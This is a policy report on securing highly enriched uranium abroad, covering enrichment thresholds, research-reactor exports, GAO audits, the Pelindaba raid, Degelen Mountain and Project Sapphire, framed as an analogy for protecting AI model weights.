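# Removing dangerous material instead of protecting it in place: the nuclear record and AI model weights

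## Bomb-usable uranium and how it came to be scattered

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium in which at least a fifth of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. It makes good reactor fuel and can also form the core of a nuclear weapon. From the 1950s onward, the United States and the Soviet Union shipped HEU to research reactors in dozens of countries, many of them at universities or in cities, where security was modest. Since the 1990s, governments worried about theft have mainly either paid for better locks, alarms and guards at the sites or removed the material. In this report, the holder is the state or institution that has the material, and the donor is the state or body that pays to reduce the risk from it. The donor has most often been the United States.

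Anyone who wants to keep thieves away from the model weights of a frontier AI system, the file of learned numbers that makes the model work, faces a similar choice. They can harden the site that holds the file or move the file to a safer one. How useful the nuclear record is for making that choice depends on the details, starting with the material itself.

### Enrichment, the 20% line and the 25-kilogram figure

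Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only slightly heavier, so separating the two requires an industrial plant. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90% or more. Legally, uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU).

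The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) explains that the amount of uranium needed for a weapon falls steeply as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20%. The US Atomic Energy Commission set 20% as the dividing line in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, later adopted it.

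The best technical case for a line near 20% concerns plutonium, the other main bomb material. Some of the uranium-238 in a running reactor turns into plutonium, so fuel of very low enrichment is harder to use in a bomb but produces more plutonium. The committee compared two reactors of 40 megawatts. One runs on natural uranium and makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon. The other runs on weapons-grade uranium and makes less than 100 grams, but it needs about 30 kg of fresh HEU every year. According to calculations, fuel enriched to about 20% is the least useful to a bomb-maker when both its uranium and the plutonium it produces are considered. Some specialists dispute whether uranium just under the 20% line is safe enough, but governments have built their programmes on that line.

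The usual yardstick for one weapon's worth of HEU is 25 kg. This is the approximate amount for which, in the IAEA's words, "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", with an allowance for losses in processing. It counts only the uranium-235, so at 80% enrichment it corresponds to about 31 kg of uranium. People often misstate what the figure means. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, wrote in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) that a bomb takes "as little as" 25 kg, but the figure is not a minimum, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, nor is it a critical mass.

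The IAEA uses the number to plan inspections, which should be frequent enough that a state cannot divert that quantity between visits. A lower figure would mean more visits, and Moore notes that this makes any change politically charged because the agency is short of money. The 25 kg figure is therefore useful for giving a sense of scale, but it is a poor guide to whether a site with 15 kg is safe.

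### Fresh fuel, spent fuel and fading radioactivity

Fresh fuel, which has never run in a reactor, is only weakly radioactive, so a thief could handle it without special protection. Spent fuel has run in a reactor and contains fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which give off dangerous gamma rays. The uranium in spent fuel is still worth stealing. In *Global Cleanout* (2006), Glaser and von Hippel estimated that spent HEU fuel retains about half its original uranium-235, and they calculated that fuel that started at 93% enrichment would still be above 75% after heavy use. A thief would have to cope with the radiation and then separate the uranium chemically.

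The IAEA treats a spent fuel element as "self-protecting" while the dose rate one metre away exceeds one sievert (100 rem) an hour. A dose of five sieverts received within two weeks would kill about half of the adults exposed. IAEA guidelines reserve their strictest measures for sites with 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in fresh HEU. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), the guidelines allow a site to guard fuel one category less strictly while its radiation stays above the self-protection threshold.

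That radiation fades, and research reactor fuel typically stops being self-protecting 25 years after it leaves the reactor, according to Glaser and von Hippel, though the time varies a good deal. Pond and Matos (1994), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, showed how to estimate it from the mass of fuel burned, the fraction burned and the power at which the fuel ran. Fuel in critical assemblies, which are very low-power mock-ups of reactor cores, hardly becomes radioactive. The National Academies committee warned that such facilities can store hundreds or even thousands of kilograms of this fuel.

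Spent fuel therefore becomes easier to steal the longer it sits in storage. Most of the world's research reactors date from the 1960s and 1970s, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. A fuel element removed from one of them in 1975 would typically have lost its protection by about 2000.

The threshold of one sievert an hour may itself be too low. In *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel* (2002), Lyman and Kuperman argued that it is of doubtful value against attackers willing to accept long-term injury. They thought a credible standard would require a dose high enough to disable thieves before they finished, and that most irradiated research reactor fuel would not meet it. Their argument is hard to dismiss after the attacks of September 2001, and by their standard the gap between fresh and spent fuel is smaller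 than the guidelines imply.

### How suppliers spread it

President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953. Under the programme, the United States supplied research reactors and their fuel to countries that promised not to develop nuclear weapons. Research reactors are small reactors that produce neutrons for training students, testing materials and making medical isotopes. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, the United States offered foreign buyers fuel enriched to 20%, although its own research reactors typically ran on weapons-grade uranium.

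Three years later it began to export HEU too. Researchers want an intense stream of neutrons from a compact core, and the simplest way to get one is to pack in more uranium-235. The LEU fuels of the time could not produce many of the conditions they wanted. HEU fuel also lasted longer and, according to GAO, cost less over time because operators refuelled less often. Reactors that had started on LEU switched to HEU, and suppliers relaxed their export limits to meet the demand. American HEU exports peaked at nearly three tons a year in the late 1960s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). If most of that was weapons-grade, each peak year's shipments were roughly a hundred times the IAEA's planning figure for one weapon.

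The Soviet Union also supplied research reactors to other countries. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a report to the US National Security Council from about 1960, described Soviet aid as confined mainly to the Soviet bloc, with research reactors also going to Yugoslavia and the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria. The Soviet Union used weapons-grade fuel at home and capped the enrichment of its exports at 80%, still far above the 20% line. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union built hundreds of research reactors, at home and in more than 40 other countries.

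The National Academies committee put civilian HEU at slightly more than 60 tons worldwide, about a twentieth of the military total. But a thief needs only one poorly guarded site with enough material, and civilian sites tend to be smaller and poorer than military ones. In 2004 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs most of this work, estimated that 128 research reactors and associated facilities each had at least 20 kg of HEU.

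By 1991 Soviet engineers had converted most of the foreign reactors that Moscow supplied from 80% enriched fuel to 36%, which is still HEU. The collapse of the Soviet Union halted that effort and left several newly independent states with HEU-fuelled reactors and material that had been Moscow's responsibility. Kazakhstan also had a stock of HEU at a fuel plant, and the United States flew it out in 1994 in an operation called Project Sapphire. The largest civilian stock stayed in Russia, which still had more than half of the world total in 2006, by Glaser and von Hippel's count.

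### Theft, and use by the holder

Scattered HEU poses two dangers, and a remedy for one may do little about the other. An armed group or an employee with access may steal the material, or the state holding it may break its promise and use it in a weapon. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the concern was about states. After September 2001, concern shifted toward terrorists, and most of the money went to countering that threat.

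Measures that leave no HEU at a site work well against theft. Baine (2005) stresses in *Cleaning House* that enrichment requires large industrial facilities that only states have. A terrorist group therefore has to get uranium that is already enriched, and a reactor site with only LEU offers it very little. Stronger vaults and more alert guards also help, but less so against staff who are allowed inside.

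Guards and vaults don't protect the material from the state that holds it, because that state controls them. The IAEA's safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections, address this danger by raising the chance that others will notice a diversion in time, but inspectors cannot physically prevent one. Replacing HEU with LEU is also a weaker remedy against a state, because a state with an enrichment plant can enrich LEU further. The National Academies committee judged that such a state could process a reactor's supply in a very short time, even in a small and perhaps undeclared facility. Taking the material out of the country deprives the state of that material, but not of any ability it has to make more.

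### The remedies and the programmes

Protection in place means improving guards, vaults, alarms and accounting at the site where the material stays. Removal means taking the material out of the holder's country to be stored or destroyed elsewhere, and is usually called repatriation when the material returns to the country that first supplied it. Other remedies lie between these two. Conversion changes a reactor to run on LEU instead of HEU. Down-blending mixes HEU with uranium of lower enrichment to produce LEU. Consolidation moves material from many sites to fewer, better guarded ones, so that a state can spend more of its security budget on each.

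Donors often combine converting reactors, removing or blending down their uranium, and guarding it. A converted reactor still has its old highly enriched uranium on site until somebody ships it out or blends it down, and guards have to watch it in the meantime.

The first organised effort was conversion. In 1978 the United States began its Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme, at first to end foreign customers' dependence on the HEU it supplied, and the Soviet Union soon started a similar one. In 1991 Congress authorised Cooperative Threat Reduction, known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it, through which the Department of Defense helped Russia and other former Soviet states secure nuclear weapons and material. The Department of Energy started programmes to upgrade security at research reactors abroad in 1993 and at sites across the former Soviet Union in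 1995. From 1996 the United States took back spent fuel it had supplied, and from 2002 Russia did the same with American help.

In May 2004 the Department of Energy combined six existing programmes into the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) to convert reactors, remove or dispose of surplus material, and protect what remained. For a decade, a single office was responsible for both guarding civilian material abroad and removing it. A reorganisation in January 2015 split these responsibilities, giving conversion and removal to a new Office of Material Management and Minimization and site security to another part of NNSA.

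The newer office is still operating, and the Department of Energy included it in its budget request for fiscal 2027. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) reports that donors and holders had cleared 33 countries and Taiwan of all HEU by 2020. In 2026 NNSA said that it and its predecessors had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium since 1996. It gave this total after a team packed uranium from an old research reactor in Venezuela into a spent fuel cask and sent it by sea to the United States. Technicians at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina will process the uranium for reuse, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

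## Protection in place: what donors install and what risk remains

Protection in place is usually the quickest help a donor can offer, because the reactor keeps running and nobody has to find a country willing to take the fuel. But the donor then depends on the holder's staff to watch the cameras, lock the doors and call the police long after the contractors have left.

### What a donor pays for

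Donors follow IAEA guidelines on physical protection, first issued in 1972. According to GAO's 2009 audit, under these guidelines a site should have barriers such as vaults and fences, sensors and alarms, procedures for controlling the material, and guards and outside response forces with adequate equipment and training. Sensors alert guards to an intruder, and barriers delay the intruder until help arrives. Good accounting protects against staff who steal a little at a time, and it lets the site find out after a break-in whether anything is missing. Under the guidelines, the state should also have laws that require protection and officials who check that sites comply.

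The guidelines are not binding, but US agencies have used them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, checks that a country buying HEU has security at least comparable to what the guidelines recommend. NNSA also used them to decide which upgrades a reactor needed.

Designers must also set a "design basis threat", a written assumption about how many attackers to prepare for and how well equipped they will be. NNSA used the holder's version if there was one, and otherwise its own.

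At research reactors abroad, NNSA designed security around a strategy called "alert and notify". The guards on site raise the alarm, and police or soldiers from elsewhere help them contain and defeat the attackers before the attackers can steal the material or sabotage the reactor. A stricter strategy, "denial", requires the site's own guards and barriers to detect, delay and defeat attackers before they reach their target. Denial is expensive, and governments use it mainly where they keep nuclear weapons or major weapon components.

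Alert and notify works only if the police arrive before the thieves get through the remaining barriers. Suppose a sensor goes off at the fence, and the doors and vault beyond it would delay a well-equipped gang for twenty minutes. A police unit ten minutes away can stop the theft, but one forty minutes away can only chase the thieves. A thicker vault door would delay the gang longer, and the police can reach the vault sooner if they have practised the route and know whom to ask for at the gate.

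The U.S. Department of Energy's *Global Threat Reduction Initiative*, a programme plan with figures to December 2008, divides a security upgrade into five steps. Specialists assess the site and design the new system, the holder commits to maintaining it, contractors install it, and the site tests it in an exercise. For foreign research reactors, experts from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the upgrades and local security firms did most of the installation. The upgrades included reinforced vaults for HEU fuel, steel doors in place of glass ones, motion detectors, cameras, and fortified alarm stations where guards could follow the sensors and call for help.

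### What auditors found at upgraded reactors

The reactor security programme covered 22 reactors in 16 countries that no other US programme was helping. Four of them ran on LEU, and NNSA included those because of the danger of sabotage. By August 2009 it had upgraded 18 of the 22 for about $8 million, or roughly $450,000 each, and it planned to spend another $6 million before the upgrades ended in 2010.

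GAO sent auditors to five reactors in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Romania and Serbia to see what the money had achieved. NNSA had finished its upgrades at four of them and was still working at the fifth. The auditors inspected the equipment, asked managers, guards, police and regulators a standard set of questions, and compared what they saw with the IAEA guidelines.

The new equipment was in place at the four finished sites, and GAO judged that the upgraded reactors generally met the guidelines. But the auditors found conditions that fell short at four of the five reactors. Two had never held a joint exercise for the on-site guards and the forces that were supposed to help them, and one of these had no formal plan for an attempted theft. Staff at one reactor let visitors into restricted areas without searching them, and staff at another did not search vehicles. One operator did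 no routine inventory checks and had no exact count of its spent HEU fuel. Another gave people access to nuclear material without background checks. Its country had no law on the security of nuclear facilities, and the regulator had written no rules for them.

Most of these failures involve routine procedures rather than equipment. NNSA had concentrated on equipment, and GAO noted that the agency had done little about procedures at foreign reactors, although it helped American reactors with theirs. The missing exercises are probably the most serious failure. Under alert and notify, the outside force is supposed to defeat the attackers, and at two of the five reactors nobody had checked whether it could. The Department of Energy's own plan called for an exercise as the last step of an upgrade.

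GAO acknowledged that its sample of five reactors cannot show how common such gaps were. The auditors chose sites that still had HEU and considered when NNSA had finished work there, so security at the reactors they did not visit could have been better or worse. They also did not test whether a thief would have succeeded. But the cases show that a site can have a new vault and a new alarm station and still lack a tested response. GAO found shortfalls of this general kind in several countries, and a donor who counts completed upgrades will miss them.

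The programme was also voluntary, and some holders were slow to accept help. One government took two years to decide whether it wanted the money and then delayed approving the design, so weaknesses that NNSA had identified as early as 2002 were still there in 2009. Another turned down repeated offers over nine years. Two more would not accept upgrades until they had settled other nuclear agreements with the United States. By then NNSA judged the terrorist threat near their reactors too high to wait for new security systems and planned to remove the fuel instead.

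Equipment also wears out. NNSA bought maintenance contracts for some sites and required the holders to promise in writing that they would pay for maintenance once the contracts expired. Sandia's experts told the auditors that nothing could substitute for return visits to check whether the upgrades still worked, but NNSA had no specific plans for such visits after 2010. It was relying on a new IAEA programme, due to start with pilots at three reactors, to help operators with maintenance and procedures.

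### How often anyone checks

In April 2009 President Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. The Department of Energy aimed to upgrade protection at 43 buildings. GAO's 2015 audit found that it had finished 32 by the end of 2013, all at three sites in Russia. Work there later stopped with eight more planned buildings unfinished.

The number of buildings measures how much work donors did, but it is weak evidence of how secure the material is. Visits by US inspectors are better evidence. Under its nuclear cooperation agreements, the United States requires partner countries to protect the material it has supplied, and teams from several US agencies visit sites to compare their security with the IAEA guidelines. The teams made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010. Sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and did not on 21. The other seven visits produced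 no result because the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing.

Later results were better. Between April 2009 and March 2015, teams assessed 43 sites and found that 32, or about three quarters, met the guidelines at the first visit, compared with about half in the earlier period. (The share is approximate because GAO also lists 13 sites that did not meet them, which would bring the total to 45.) The two periods overlap and the teams did not visit the same sites in each, so some of the improvement may come from where they went. Six of the sites that fell short were in Category I, the class with the strictest requirements.

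These figures cover only the sites inspectors visited. GAO identified 11 sites that no US team had visited for at least 20 years and that had enough US-supplied HEU to fall into the top two categories. Together they held 2,261 kg of fresh HEU and 1,327 kg of irradiated HEU. That is more than twice the amount of HEU and plutonium that the department removed or disposed of during the four-year effort. The agencies' goal was to visit every Category I site at least once in five years.

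An unvisited site may still be well guarded. Some governments have paid to upgrade their sites to meet US export rules, and some of those that restricted access were major allies. But the United States can inspect only where the host agrees. The Department of Energy told GAO that political difficulties had delayed or blocked some visits, and GAO replied that it was not clear the department had asked to visit all 11. Without these visits, the US government could not confirm that more than three and a half tonnes of HEU it had exported was safe from theft.

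### The break-in at Pelindaba

Audits compare a site with a list of requirements. Armed intruders have seldom tested a site's security, so the attack on Pelindaba in November 2007 is unusually informative. Pelindaba is a research centre west of Pretoria where South Africa keeps nearly a quarter of a ton of weapons-usable uranium. It had electric fencing and round-the-clock cameras, and Pretoria News' *Attack at Pelindaba nuclear facility* ranked it among the country's most secure installations. Necsa, the state company that runs it, had begun improving its security in 2006.

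In the early hours of 8 November, two armed groups tried to break in at different points. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* gives Necsa's account of the first group. Four men who already knew about the security measures disabled several layers of protection at the fence and cut their way through. They broke into the fire station, took a ladder from one of its vehicles and climbed to the first floor of the emergency control centre. Anton Gerber, an emergency services officer, raised the alarm and fought them. They shot him in the chest before they fled, but he survived.

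Luck played a part in this. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*, an investigation by two journalists, Gerber was off duty, keeping his fiancée company while she covered a colleague's shift. Her dog barked, he saw the intruders, and she phoned for help. The journalists write that security forces never confronted the raiders. That may be true of the first group, but Sowetan's *No threat to reactor* (2008) reports that a security patrol exchanged fire with the second and drove it off. Necsa said the men took a computer, but the journalists mention only a mobile phone, which the raiders soon threw away.

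Nobody has established what the men wanted. Necsa called the raid an armed robbery in World Nuclear News' *Armed robbery at Pelindaba* (2007), published the next day. Its chief executive, Rob Adam, soon said that the two attempts "must have been co-ordinated", though he had no evidence yet, according to AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007). Adam later hired a private investigator, who concluded in March 2009 that the raiders had planned carefully, had special training and inside help, and were probably after the uranium. Necsa has never published that report, and the Center for Public Integrity's account of it relies on people who knew its contents.

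The South African government maintained that the intruders were ordinary criminals, and told American diplomats so, according to a confidential US memo quoted in Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*. The same article describes leaked intelligence files that blamed China. Matthew Bunn, a former White House adviser on nuclear security, thought the burglary theory absurd: "Nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt security fence to steal someone's cellphone."

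There is strong evidence that the raiders had inside knowledge. Necsa itself said that the men knew the security measures in advance, and William Tobey, a senior NNSA official at the time, was convinced that insiders took part, though he remained unsure what the raiders were after. The argument that they came for the uranium is weaker, because it relies on a report that few people have read and on the difficulty of explaining why petty thieves would go to so much trouble.

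An IAEA team that visited in January 2008, at South Africa's invitation, reported no evidence that the raiders had threatened sensitive nuclear areas. It called the existing upgrade plan an "appropriate basis" for protecting the site and recommended further training and equipment. A former US intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity that the men could have reached the uranium if they had been more determined. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the raiders never tried the vault, which was the last barrier, and the break-in tested only the fence, the alarms and the response.

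The fence and some of the alarms failed against people who knew how they worked. Necsa suspended a group of its security staff, including the manager, while it investigated. The raid doesn't show how well the finished American upgrade would perform, because NNSA's work at Pelindaba continued until January 2015. But better equipment of the same kind would have the same weakness if someone on the staff described it to the attackers. South Africa has refused to give up the uranium, so it can only be protected by guarding it well where it is.

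### Plutonium under concrete at Degelen Mountain

Removal proved impractical at Degelen Mountain in Kazakhstan, although the holder, unlike the one at Pelindaba, would have welcomed it. The mountain was part of the Semipalatinsk test site, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests. Some of these failed, and others were small experiments that never produced a full nuclear explosion, so recoverable plutonium remained in tunnels, shallow boreholes and steel chambers. The Soviet military left when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia told the Kazakhs little about what lay there.

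Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the site in April 1998. Hecker (2023) recalls driving past a deserted guard post with its barrier up and finding kilometre-long trenches that scavengers had dug with industrial earth-moving equipment to get copper cable. His Kazakh hosts told him they could do nothing to stop the digging and were not sure they had the legal right to try. He estimated at the time that as much as 200 kg of plutonium might lie in the area, enough for at least a dozen weapons, although specialists still dispute how much anyone could have recovered.

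An earlier American project had already closed the tunnels to prevent new nuclear tests, but it did nothing about the plutonium inside. An unguarded barrier only delays people who have enough time to get around it, and the scavengers got past the plugs by drilling in from above. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) reports that a 2003 survey found they had broken into more than 70% of the tunnels.

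American officials first wanted to dig up the plutonium and send it to Russia, but Russia did not want it. Radi Ilkaev, who ran the Russian weapons laboratory involved, had told Hecker that returning to the site would expose his country to the cost of cleaning up all of it. The three governments had also agreed to call the plutonium "nuclear waste" in official documents, to avoid admitting that Kazakhstan had weapons material it had not declared to the IAEA. Russian law banned the import of nearly all radioactive waste, and changing the law would have drawn attention to a secret project. The Pentagon agency in charge also worried about the expense.

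Kazakh crews sealed the plutonium in place. They built a concrete cover, modeled on the one at Chernobyl, over the shallow boreholes, and filled the steel chambers with cement, sand and water. The mixture made the plutonium hard to separate on the spot and too heavy to carry off easily. As at a reactor, the concrete was meant to force thieves to bring in heavy machinery and stay for a long time, so that monitoring would give the authorities a chance to catch them.

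For a while the project increased the risk of theft. Work on the cover began in August 2000 and stopped for the winter. American funding then lapsed while Washington reviewed the programme and the Kazakh parliament considered a new agreement. Scavengers came back in the summer of 2001 and broke into some of the boreholes. The half-built cover showed them where to look, and the only other protection was a barbed-wire fence. The three governments could conclude that nobody had taken any plutonium only because Russian scientists had made a rough inventory before construction started, which they compared with a new survey.

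The crews finished the cover in August 2003. Work on the other locations took until October 2012, largely because Russian officials suspected the Americans of spying and released information gradually. In 2005 they revealed that about 100 kg of recoverable plutonium was still inside the mountain. The whole operation took 17 years and cost $150 million. The governments did not leave everything in place, however. In 2006 Russia agreed to take back two pieces of sensitive equipment.

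There is no evidence that scavengers ever removed plutonium, though they came within yards of it and broke into two of the containers. It is less certain how long the concrete will keep the plutonium safe. Plutonium specialists told Harrell and Hoffman that the cement makes it very difficult to recover for a bomb. But Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering had written in 2008 that cement was not a very effective way to lock plutonium up, because it could be recovered relatively easily. Nobody has studied what will happen as water seeps in over hundreds of years.

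Sealing was possible at Degelen because nobody needed the material again. Staff at a working reactor have to handle the fuel regularly, so the operator cannot pour concrete over it, and protection depends much more on people.

### Why officials called reactor upgrades interim

The U.S. Department of Energy plan describes conversion and removal as "permanent threat reduction", and protection as a way to reduce the risk "until a permanent threat reduction solution can be implemented". The officials at NNSA and Sandia who carried out the upgrades agreed, telling the auditors that the reactors would eventually need to switch to LEU and send their HEU back.

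One reason was that converting a reactor and shipping out its fuel takes years. At four reactors, one each in Greece and Portugal and two in Romania, NNSA upgraded the security first and later removed all the HEU. At one of the Romanian reactors, it decided against further improvements because the fuel was due to leave within months.

Upkeep was also a problem, because guards and alarms have to work every night for as long as the material stays, whereas a shipment happens once. NNSA had already spent $760,000 at one of the reactors that GAO visited. It expected to spend $650,000 more before the site met the guidelines, and a further $378,000 on maintenance over the next several years. These sums are small for a government, but upkeep continues indefinitely, and the holder eventually has to pay for it. GAO concluded that removing the HEU would be the most effective security improvement.

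The plan called for secure long-term storage, not just temporary protection, for spent fuel from the BN-350, a closed reactor in Kazakhstan. That fuel contained about 10 tonnes of HEU and 3 tonnes of plutonium, far more than the programme expected to remove from all other countries combined. Interim upgrades also have no end date when a holder refuses to give up the material. At Pelindaba, the uranium was still in the vault when NNSA finished its work in 2015, more than seven years after the raid.

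## Removal: Project Sapphire step by step

In Project Sapphire, the United States flew about 600 kg of HEU out of a factory in Kazakhstan, six years before Kazakh crews began pouring concrete over the plutonium at Degelen Mountain, in another part of the country. It was the first American removal of weapons-usable material from the former Soviet Union. Many of the people involved later described it, and their accounts sometimes conflict.

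### Where removal begins and ends

Removal means sending the material to another country, where the receiving site becomes responsible for guarding it and accounting for it. Consolidating or down-blending material at home does not count as removal, because the same state keeps custody.

Moving uranium enriched to 90% does not lower its enrichment, so somebody still has to guard it. The donor's initial gain is the difference in security between the two sites, minus any risk the journey adds. The recent transfer from Venezuela, one of many later removals, was completed when an office of the US Department of Energy "took custody" of 13 kg of HEU in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*.

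### The plant director's offer

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk had supplied almost half the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors. After the Soviet collapse, its Russian orders stopped and its employees went months without pay. Its warehouses held HEU that the plant had once been making into fuel for a class of Soviet attack submarines. Kassenova writes in *Project Sapphire* (2022) that Kazakhstan's leaders had no use for the material and were about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. They decided to offer it to the United States and deliberately did so informally.

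In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, in the office of a hunting equipment company. Later that day Mette told Weber and the ambassador, William Courtney, that he had uranium, but did not say how much or how highly enriched it was. In December a messenger from Mette passed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos."

Janet Bogue, who joined the embassy in 1994, remembered the start differently. In oral history excerpts that Miranda Allegar prepared, Bogue says the Kazakh science minister told one of her colleagues the secret after a day's skiing. Both conversations may have taken place, but Mette's approach probably came first, because Weber was there in 1993, before Bogue arrived.

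### Washington's delay and the samples

Officials in Washington asked the embassy for more information and then did nothing for a month. Kassenova suggests that they were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, and that nobody had a template for such an operation. Bogue is more critical, recalling that officials expected the operation to be expensive, asked why the Kazakhs couldn't look after the uranium themselves, and insisted that it could not be highly enriched. Embassy staff visiting Washington pointed at a map to show how near Iran and Iraq were. They also warned how bad it would look in the *Washington Post* if somebody stole uranium that the United States had refused.

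By the end of January 1994, Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, had assembled a "tiger team" from seven parts of the government, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. In February, President Nazarbayev visited Washington and agreed to let an American expert into the plant.

Weber visited Ulba with Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The National Security Archive (2014) dates the visit to March. The two men found the uranium behind an antique-looking padlock. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* (2026), a worker scraped a file along one of the metal rods, and the rod threw off sparks. Gift took 11 samples home in glass vials.

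The laboratory report came in July, about ten months after Mette's approach. It confirmed the enrichment and showed high levels of beryllium, a toxic metal. Starr said that about 200 kg of the stockpile was nearly pure weapons-grade metal, which a bomb-maker could use with almost no processing.

### Why the team did not choose to guard the plant

Officials disagreed in public about how safe the uranium was. Defense Secretary William Perry said at a press conference that the Kazakhs "were guarding this material properly", though it was a great drain on their resources (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1994). But Starr told Tirpak, "We found it to be vulnerable" (*Project Sapphire*, 1995).

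The details support Starr's account. The Kazakhs had installed locks and gates and posted militiamen with dogs, but Starr thought these would not stop a determined terrorist team or well-armed criminals. The plant employed more than 14,000 people, and staff tracked the uranium by hand in record books, without radiation sensors or chemical tests, according to The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*. An employee who altered the books could have hidden a theft for a long time. Perry was thanking a foreign government in front of its ambassador, so he may have been more diplomatic.

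The tiger team considered tightening security at Ulba but quickly rejected it. Tirpak reports that it would have needed a huge investment and then regular upkeep payments that Kazakhstan could not afford. The Manassas Journal Messenger calls the same proposal the "cheap option" and says the team ruled it out because the country's political future was uncertain. Neither account gives a figure, so the cost is hard to judge. Starr also objected that the United States would always have had some doubt about how secure the material was.

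Removal was more attractive because the receiving site, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, already guarded a far larger stock of HEU. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the Kazakh uranium would take up 0.11% of the site's capacity and require no extra staff. To protect the uranium at Ulba, the donor would have had to pay for a modern security system for that stock alone. This is a good argument for removal, but only where a secure site with spare room already exists.

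Fear of Iran made the removal more urgent, although there is little evidence that Iran wanted this uranium. Starr said information suggested that Iran knew of the plant, and visitors found crates there with Tehran addresses. According to The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire*, Iranians had come to the plant for beryllium, which Kazakhstan declined to sell. Perry said he knew of no attempt to target the HEU.

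### Russia, the lawyers and Tennessee

Some American officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back. That would also have been a removal, and it would have spared Washington the legal and practical trouble. The State Department worried about its relations with Moscow. Kazakhstan wanted to deal only with the United States, and some of Starr's team thought that asking Russia's permission would insult a newly sovereign state. But Russia had inherited the Soviet nuclear complex and might claim the material, and the aircraft would have to cross Russian airspace.

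Officials in Moscow at first denied that the uranium existed, and one junior official at the atomic energy ministry asked for a cut of the proceeds. Vice President Gore then wrote to inform the Russian prime minister of the removal, without asking for his consent, and Nazarbayev telephoned President Yeltsin. Russia did not object.

It is still unclear whether Moscow had forgotten the uranium or did not want to admit to it. Laumulin (1995), in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies*, reports that Russia refused to buy the material, calling it "nuclear waste". The ministry maintained that Ulba should have had only 167 kg of beryllium alloy and 27.5 kg of uranium dioxide powder. Laumulin, a former Kazakh diplomat, suspected that Moscow was saving face.

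The American side had its own obstacles. The Nunn-Lugar law did not specifically authorise the Pentagon to buy nuclear material and bring it to the United States, so every payment required long consultations with lawyers. Federal law also required a public assessment of the environmental effects. Starr's team left the quantity and chemistry of the uranium out of the assessment because they feared that thieves would learn of the plan and get to Ulba first. In August, O'Leary briefed the candidates in Tennessee's election campaign, and none of them leaked the plan.

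President Clinton signed the order on 7 October 1994. The team had hoped to start by the end of the summer, and the delay pushed the flights home into the Kazakh winter.

### Packing the uranium

The fullest record of what followed is the *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a formerly secret summary written from the point of view of the military staff who went along. The team had 31 members: 25 technicians from the company that ran Y-12, a communications specialist, a doctor, and four people from the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that checked compliance with arms treaties. Three C-5 transports, the largest aircraft in the US Air Force, flew them and their equipment to Ust-Kamenogorsk on 9 and 10 October.

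The uranium was in 1,032 containers of various shapes. They held uranium metal, oxide pellets, rods of uranium-beryllium alloy, contaminated graphite and scraps from old production runs. The technicians emptied the containers inside glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. They measured the contents, baked some to drive off moisture, and sealed everything in small steel cans. Beryllium complicated the work because too much of it in a package could help set off a chain reaction, and the amount varied between containers.

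The cans went into 448 steel drums. The team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November.

Packing also made the uranium easier to steal. Before, it had been corrosive, awkward to move and scattered among assorted containers. The new drums could survive a plane crash, and anyone could handle them without special equipment. Until the aircraft came, thieves could have moved the uranium by truck.

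The team kept secrecy poorly during the weeks when it mattered most. Some of the civilian technicians telephoned home on local lines and discussed classified details in their hotel, where foreigners could hear them. The report praises their technical skill but calls their leader inexperienced, and recommends that a more senior commander lead the next mission. It also describes an obstructive plant employee who led two Americans into a building where beryllium and uranium metal was burning, though both happened to be wearing respirators.

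### The icy road and the flight to Dover

Bad weather, breakdowns and out-of-date forecasts kept the aircraft away for three days. The Pentagon had ordered five C-5s for the pickup, but only three reached the base in Turkey, and duty officers could not explain what had happened to the other two.

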